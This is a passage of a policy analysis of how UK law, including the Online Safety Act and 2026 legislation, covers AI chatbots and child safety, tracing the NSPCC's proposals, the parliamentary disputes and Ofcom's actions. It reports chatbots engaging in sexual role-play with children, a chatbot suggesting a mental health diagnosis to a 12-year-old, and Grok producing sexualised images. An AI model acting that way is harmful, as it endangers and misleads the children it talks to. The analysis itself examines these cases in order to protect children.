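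The rule on pornography, by contrast, doesn't depend on sharing or searching. A company whose chatbot can generate pornographic images, video or audio must use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from them. Ofcom's letter did not include text in that list, though chatbots can hold sexual conversations in text alone. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users, including children, according to The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns*. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. A stand-alone chatbot that offered such role-play only in text would apparently have fallen outside both the pornography rule and the main safety duties.

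Other laws still apply to stand-alone chatbots. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, told the same committee that his office could regulate any AI product that processes personal data, as most do. The office had already challenged Snapchat over whether it had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, and Snapchat eventually satisfied the office. So data protection law can force a company to think about children, but it governs how the company uses their information. A chatbot can give a child dangerous advice without misusing that information.

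The Act also limits which harms count, even on services it covers. A 12-year-old girl told Childline that ChatGPT had answered her questions by saying she might have anxiety or depression, and that she had started to believe it. A wrong or careless diagnosis is not among the main types of harmful content that the Act lists, and Bunting said that the Act had no general provision for misinformation that harms children. Extending the Act to every chatbot would deal with answers that encourage self-harm but might not help this girl. A general duty of care could cover her case if the company should reasonably have foreseen the harm.

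### Analysis: the NSPCC's 2019 tests applied to chatbots

The NSPCC's original plan would also have left out stand-alone chatbots. A company that sells one in Britain meets two of the charity's four tests, because it is a commercial provider and offers an online service to UK users. It almost certainly fails the requirement that users create most of the content, because the model writes the replies. The remaining test required a service to offer social networking, messaging or comments and to encourage users to interact. A stand-alone chatbot would fail that test even if users were considered to create the replies by asking for them, because its users have no one else on the service to interact with.

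In some respects the Act goes further than the charity's plan would have. The plan's four tests had no equivalent of the Act's search category, so they would probably have excluded the chatbot that searches the web. It is less clear whether they would have covered the library of user-made chatbots, because users create the characters but the model writes most of the words, and each user may talk only to software. Ofcom can regulate the library because the Act covers services where people can encounter content from other users, even if that content does not make up most of the service.

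Keeping the NSPCC's single broad duty, which Parliament replaced with narrower ones, would not have closed the gap in the Act's coverage of generative AI, because a duty binds only the companies to which it applies. Perrin and Woods had expected a general duty to last better than detailed rules, and they may have been right about harms, but the definition of a regulated service became outdated much faster. It would be unfair to blame the charity for not foreseeing this in 2019, when its evidence was about adults using social networks to reach children.

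The charity's 2025 proposal avoids the problem by placing the duty on generative AI companies, whether or not their users can interact with each other. But it raises a new question about which companies those are, because many apps use a model that another firm trained. If a homework app's chatbot encourages a child to skip meals, the model's developer may be the only one who can change its training, while the app company knows that most of its users are children. A workable law would have to divide responsibility between them.

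### The dispute in Parliament

The government first replied to the study in February 2025, in a written answer from the minister Feryal Clark recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark said that services covered by the Act must remove illegal content and keep children from harmful content, including when AI had generated it. Clark also said the government would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce child abuse images. Both points addressed part of the NSPCC's evidence, but neither dealt with a stand-alone chatbot that harms a child in conversation, and Clark did not respond to the demand for a duty of care.

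In April, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard from Ofcom and the government on the same morning. Ofcom's Bunting said that the legal position on chatbots was "not entirely clear" and that the Act probably did not cover merely chatting with one. He agreed with the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, that large language models such as ChatGPT were not in any category of system that Ofcom regulated under the Act. Baroness Jones, the minister, then told the committee that the Act did cover generative AI because Parliament had written it to be neutral about technology.

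Much of this disagreement arose because Jones and Bunting used "generative AI" to mean different things. Jones was talking mainly about AI-generated posts, which the Act covers when people share them, while Bunting was talking about the services that generate them. When Onwurah pressed Jones on the difference, the minister said that a service had to meet the Act's definitions to be covered, and her official, Talitha Rowland, conceded that coverage was "not totally comprehensive". By the end of the session, the government and the regulator were closer than their opening answers had suggested. But Bunting's first answer was more hesitant than his later one to Onwurah, and companies needed to know which to rely on.

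Other charities also pressed the issue. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, concentrated on Ofcom. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, complained that the regulator had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the duties on illegal content, and told it to explain how to close any loopholes. 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, gave evidence to the committee's inquiry and offered its own Children & AI Design Code, a method for finding and reducing risks throughout an AI system's life. The NSPCC differed by connecting Childline's cases with its older demand for a statutory duty of care. All three wanted stronger protection, and it is hard to credit any one of them with changing the government's position.

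The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sided with the campaigners in its July 2025 report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*. It had begun its inquiry because of online misinformation during the 2024 riots, so children were only part of its concern. It nevertheless recommended legislation to protect everyone, and children in particular, from the risks of generative AI, according to 5Rights' *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes*. It also wanted confirmation that services must act on every risk they identify, even where Ofcom's codes contain no measure for it. The NSPCC had raised much the same concern about the safe harbour.

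The government rejected the call for new legislation on generative AI and pointed instead to the work of Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*. Ofcom could not close the gap by itself because it can use only the powers Parliament has given it.

By November ministers were less confident. When Onwurah raised the conflicting evidence in the Commons, Kanishka Narayan replied that the Act covered chatbots with live search or user-to-user engagement. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson objected that this left out one-to-one conversations, where some of the worst harm occurred. Narayan said the technology secretary had commissioned work on possible gaps, according to the record on Westminster Brief. Ofcom published its guidance on chatbots the following month, explaining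 that any change to its powers was for government and Parliament. In 2026 ministers proposed a power to bring private chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to the law firm CMS.

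## New powers over chatbots and the NSPCC's demands in 2026

The government rejected new legislation on generative AI in 2025 but changed course early in 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images, including images of children. Ofcom opened an investigation. According to PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'*, the European Union announced its own at the end of January. On 16 February ministers promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) attributes the announcement to growing pressure over online safety and the misuse of AI tools.

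Grok was an odd example of the gap ministers wanted to close, because X is a user-to-user service and the Act already applied to images people shared there. If Grok had been a private app with no sharing and no web search, its maker would have had no illegal content duties, although anyone who used it to make child abuse images would still have committed a crime.

### The power over illegal AI content

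Ministers put their promise into the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already at a late stage in the House of Lords. The two ministers in charge of the Bill there wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) that work with Ofcom had revealed an "uneven application" of the 2023 Act to generative AI. Stand-alone chatbots fell outside the Act, much as Ofcom had told MPs eleven months earlier.

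The Bill became law on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the secretary of state amend any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations. The amendments must aim to reduce either the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or the risk that people will use AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes to which the Online Safety Act gives most weight. An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that content is only a small share of the total. Regulations could therefore cover stand-alone chatbots, which the NSPCC's 2019 plan and the 2023 Act both left out because their users cannot meet one another.

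Under such regulations, a company with a stand-alone chatbot might have to assess the risk of illegal content, take measures against it and report AI-generated child abuse material. Ofcom could write a code of practice for these companies, demand information from them and fine them. The regulations could cover companies abroad and exempt some kinds of service.

If a 15-year-old asks a stand-alone chatbot for a sexual image of a classmate, regulations under the new power could require the company to stop the chatbot from making it. If she asks how to hide from her parents that she is skipping meals, the chatbot's tips may be dangerous but are probably legal, and the power does not cover them. The duties that ministers may impose do not include the children's safety duties, which deal with such material. Those duties already apply to chatbots that search the web. Two chatbots built on the same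 model would therefore be subject to different duties towards the same girl, even if ministers used the new power in full.

The power also places no duty on anyone until both Houses of Parliament approve regulations. As of July 2026, ministers had not used it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) promised that the government would "act swiftly" to close the loophole, and said that the Act already covered the majority of the chatbots children used most. Section 249 requires a progress report by 31 December 2026, unless ministers lay draft regulations first. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) concluded that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

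The Act deals more directly with tools built for abuse. It creates offences of making, possessing or supplying software designed to generate child sexual abuse images, as the government had promised in February 2025, and similar offences for "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people. The law already banned AI-generated abuse images, but not the models that offenders had adapted to make them.

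### The chatbot offence that Parliament dropped

Baroness Kidron, the crossbench peer who founded 5Rights, said the government's "very broad power" was "not matched by substance", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). On 18 March the Lords approved her alternative, which would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. The offence would have covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety and, for users under 18, also material harmful to children, including encouragement of eating disorders, self-harm or bullying. Companies would have had to assess and address risks before releasing a chatbot in the UK, and the maximum penalty would have been five years in prison, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

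Kidron's proposal was closer to what the NSPCC had asked for in 2025 than the government's was, because it included legal but harmful material and required checks before release. It was also much harsher than the charity's earlier scheme for senior managers, which kept prosecution as a last resort. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a strict offence might have punished a company that had tested its product carefully.

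The Commons rejected the amendments in April, and the minister Sarah Jones offered the progress report instead. Kidron called this "process not action" and complained that the planned regulations would include neither enforcement nor redress for parents. Lord Hanson replied that the government shared her aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable method, according to Parallel Parliament. Kidron was too pessimistic about enforcement, since the enacted power allows ministers to let Ofcom fine chatbot companies. But nothing compels ministers to do so, and a fine would not give immediate help to a parent whose child is in crisis.

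On 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 against insisting on the amendments, according to the division record in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Act contains the progress report that replaced the proposed offence of supplying a chatbot that produces prohibited content. Some lawyers missed this change. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* and a summary by Wiggin both describe the proposal as a new offence, and RPC was still treating it as pending in June.

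### Complexity and scrutiny

In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, technology lawyer Lauro Fava argued that chatbots would probably need their own rules because Parliament had designed the Act's rules for social media and search. New rules would add to a law he already considered too prescriptive. He preferred laws that state an objective and let companies work out how to meet it.

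The government agreed with part of this. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) accepts that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks, and gives that as a reason for tailored duties. It also says that regulations could exempt some services or apply only above a threshold, which might make it harder to tell who has to follow the extra rules.

Fava's preferred kind of law resembles the general duty that the NSPCC proposed in 2019 and the outcome-based codes it later asked Ofcom to write. It also has the same problem, because a company told only to keep children safe cannot easily tell when it has done enough. But detailed rules have not yet been shown to work. In November 2026 the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), cited an Ofcom report on the first nine months of the children's safety duties, which found that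 children were encountering harmful content about as much as before. Extending the Act to more chatbots will achieve little if its duties do not work on the services they already cover.

Another concern is that ministers can now rewrite an Act that took Parliament years to pass. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* drew attention to how much of the Act they can change. The government argued that it needed to consult before settling the details and could not wait for another suitable bill each time the technology changed. It also pointed out that the power has a defined purpose and that both Houses must approve any regulations.

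The Act also bars ministers from using the power to change the definition of "harm". But Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. A peer who wanted to add protection against eating-disorder advice would have to vote for regulations without it or risk having none.

### A power over children's access

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law on the same day, partly fills this gap. Under section 70, ministers can require companies to keep children below a chosen age out of an internet service or particular features of it. They can also limit the hours when children use the service, or restrict functions that let strangers contact them. The power covers harm from content, including legal content. It is not limited to social networks and search engines, so ministers can use it on a stand-alone chatbot.

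However, this is a power over access, so it suits a rule that bars under-16s from a chatbot's role-play feature better than a rule about how the chatbot should answer a 16-year-old who asks about dieting. Regulations may also apply other parts of the Online Safety Act, which could let an ambitious minister go further.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act puts more pressure on ministers than the Crime and Policing Act does, because it requires them to use the power in whatever way they consider appropriate after a consultation on children's lives online. They had to publish a progress statement within three months and must lay the first regulations within 12 months of that statement, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. If they miss the deadline, they must explain why and then have six more months.

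### The NSPCC's three demands

The consultation ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026, and much of the public argument was about whether to ban children from social media. The NSPCC based its response on its research and on events where it had listened to children. The NSPCC's *How can we help make children safe online* set out three changes that the charity said would go "far beyond what a simple social media ban could achieve".

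The charity wanted companies to prove that a platform was safe and age-appropriate before children could use it. Each service would have an age limit based on its risks, like a film rating, and companies would enforce it with highly effective age assurance. The NSPCC estimated that enforcing existing limits would better protect 2.5 million children under 13. In 2020 it had opposed hard age verification for social networks as intrusive. The new position is firmer but not necessarily a reversal, since age assurance can include methods such as estimating age from a face.

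Film ratings are an imperfect model for this because, unlike a film, a social network or chatbot may change every week after it is rated, and two children can have very different experiences of it. A rating would need regular review, and someone would have to decide how much evidence counts as proof, a problem the charity had also faced in its 2019 plan.

The NSPCC also called for a ban on addictive design, including infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithms that keep children watching. It had pressed Ofcom about these features in 2024.

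The remaining demand was for safety to be built into every device, platform and AI tool. The NSPCC wanted children's phones to block nude images as standard, and it named Grok when it asked for "watertight" protection against illegal images from chatbots. It also wanted to stop chatbots giving children "dangerous or misleading information". The power over illegal content could help with illegal images but would do little about such information. The list did not repeat the charity's 2025 call for a statutory duty of care on generative AI companies, although having to prove safety in advance could be stricter than a duty to take reasonable care.

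### What the government chose

On 15 June ministers announced that they would ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. Their progress statement, also called *Growing up in the online world* (2026), reported 116,211 responses, including more than 54,000 from parents and 14,000 from children. Nine in ten parents supported a ban. In the parents' consultation, 11% of respondents thought the benefits of social media outweighed the risks, compared with 40% of children. People who answer a consultation tend to care about its subject more than most, though the government also polled representative samples. The government's expert panel was more cautious. Its preliminary view was that the negative effects were small when averaged across the population, with known harms among high-risk young people.

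A single age limit is easier to explain and enforce than the charity's ratings. It also gives a company less reason to make its product safe for 15-year-olds, who would no longer be allowed to use it. Under the NSPCC's system, a company could get a lower age limit by removing risky features. The government is restricting such features on other services, including games, where under-16s will lose access to livestreaming and contact with strangers. The livestreaming restriction is stricter than the charity's 2019 plan, which would have let a 12-year-old broadcast to contacts she had approved.

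The June plan would bar under-18s from chatbot services whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. General chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were adults to reach sexually explicit features. This should cover the text-only role-play that had apparently fallen outside the 2023 Act on some stand-alone chatbots. The government uses the NSPCC's evidence in its case for the change, quoting a 13-year-old girl who told Childline that role-playing about sex with an AI character "feels more real" than explicit material she had seen online.

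The July response added compulsory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots, with experts to advise on their length and frequency. Ministers were concerned about children becoming emotionally dependent on software that imitates friendship. Breaks may help children who talk to chatbots for hours, but they do not change the content of the chatbots' replies.

Ministers also promised to work with regulators on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and said they might ban children from using some of them if other measures failed. This promise comes closest to helping the 12-year-old who believed ChatGPT's suggestion that she had anxiety or depression. The medicines regulator can already act against chatbots that claim to diagnose or treat a mental health condition, but a general chatbot may make no such claim. In July, there was no detailed rule to put the promise into effect.

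The government stopped short of the ban on addictive design that the NSPCC wanted. Social networks will have to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds by default for 16- and 17-year-olds and block their access between midnight and 6am, but teenagers can change these settings. Ministers cited an Ofcom experiment on a mock social network in which 95% of participants still had the default settings on at the end. They acknowledged that people may behave differently on a real network, where their friends are awake and posting.

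The NSPCC opposed banning children from using virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location and so help children avoid age checks. It argued that a ban would remove a legitimate privacy tool without making children meaningfully safer. Ministers also decided against a ban or an age limit, but kept the option of acting later.

### Phones, codes and chatbot use in autumn 2026

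As of September, the government expected to lay its first regulations by the end of the year and to have the social media ban in place in spring 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New rules to protect children online* (2026). It did not intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal. The July response had allowed up to a year for the further regulations.

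Because the ban would not cover private messaging, the NSPCC concentrated on phones. On 8 June the government had given technology companies three months to introduce software that blocks nude images on children's devices. After the deadline passed, ministers announced plans to make the software compulsory. In October, NSPCC's *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026) publicised a letter from 106 MPs urging Apple and Google not to wait for the law. The charity estimated that police would have recorded 11,400 child sexual abuse image offences since June, which is roughly what the 2025 rate of almost 37,000 a year would produce. The estimate therefore shows the size of the problem better than the effect of the delay, since nobody knows how many of those offences the software would have prevented.

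On 16 November Ofcom strengthened its rules on child sexual abuse material for sites and apps (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). AI had made such material more common, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*. The change addresses the NSPCC's general complaint that the first codes required too little of companies. But Ofcom can apply its codes only to services that the Act covers, so stronger codes do not by themselves bring a stand-alone chatbot under the Act.

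Eight days later Ofcom published research on how many children use chatbots, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Among those aged 11 to 17, 81% had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily and more than half used them for homework or hobbies. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9% had turned to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to. Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the same day.

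These figures support the NSPCC's view that chatbots are now an ordinary part of childhood, which was much less clear when Childline first reported a few contacts about them. They are weaker evidence about the legal gap, because they measure use rather than harm and do not separate chatbots the Act covers from those it leaves out. If ministers are right that most popular chatbots are already covered, the children with least protection may be a small group using obscure apps, and a general survey of chatbot use could easily miss them.
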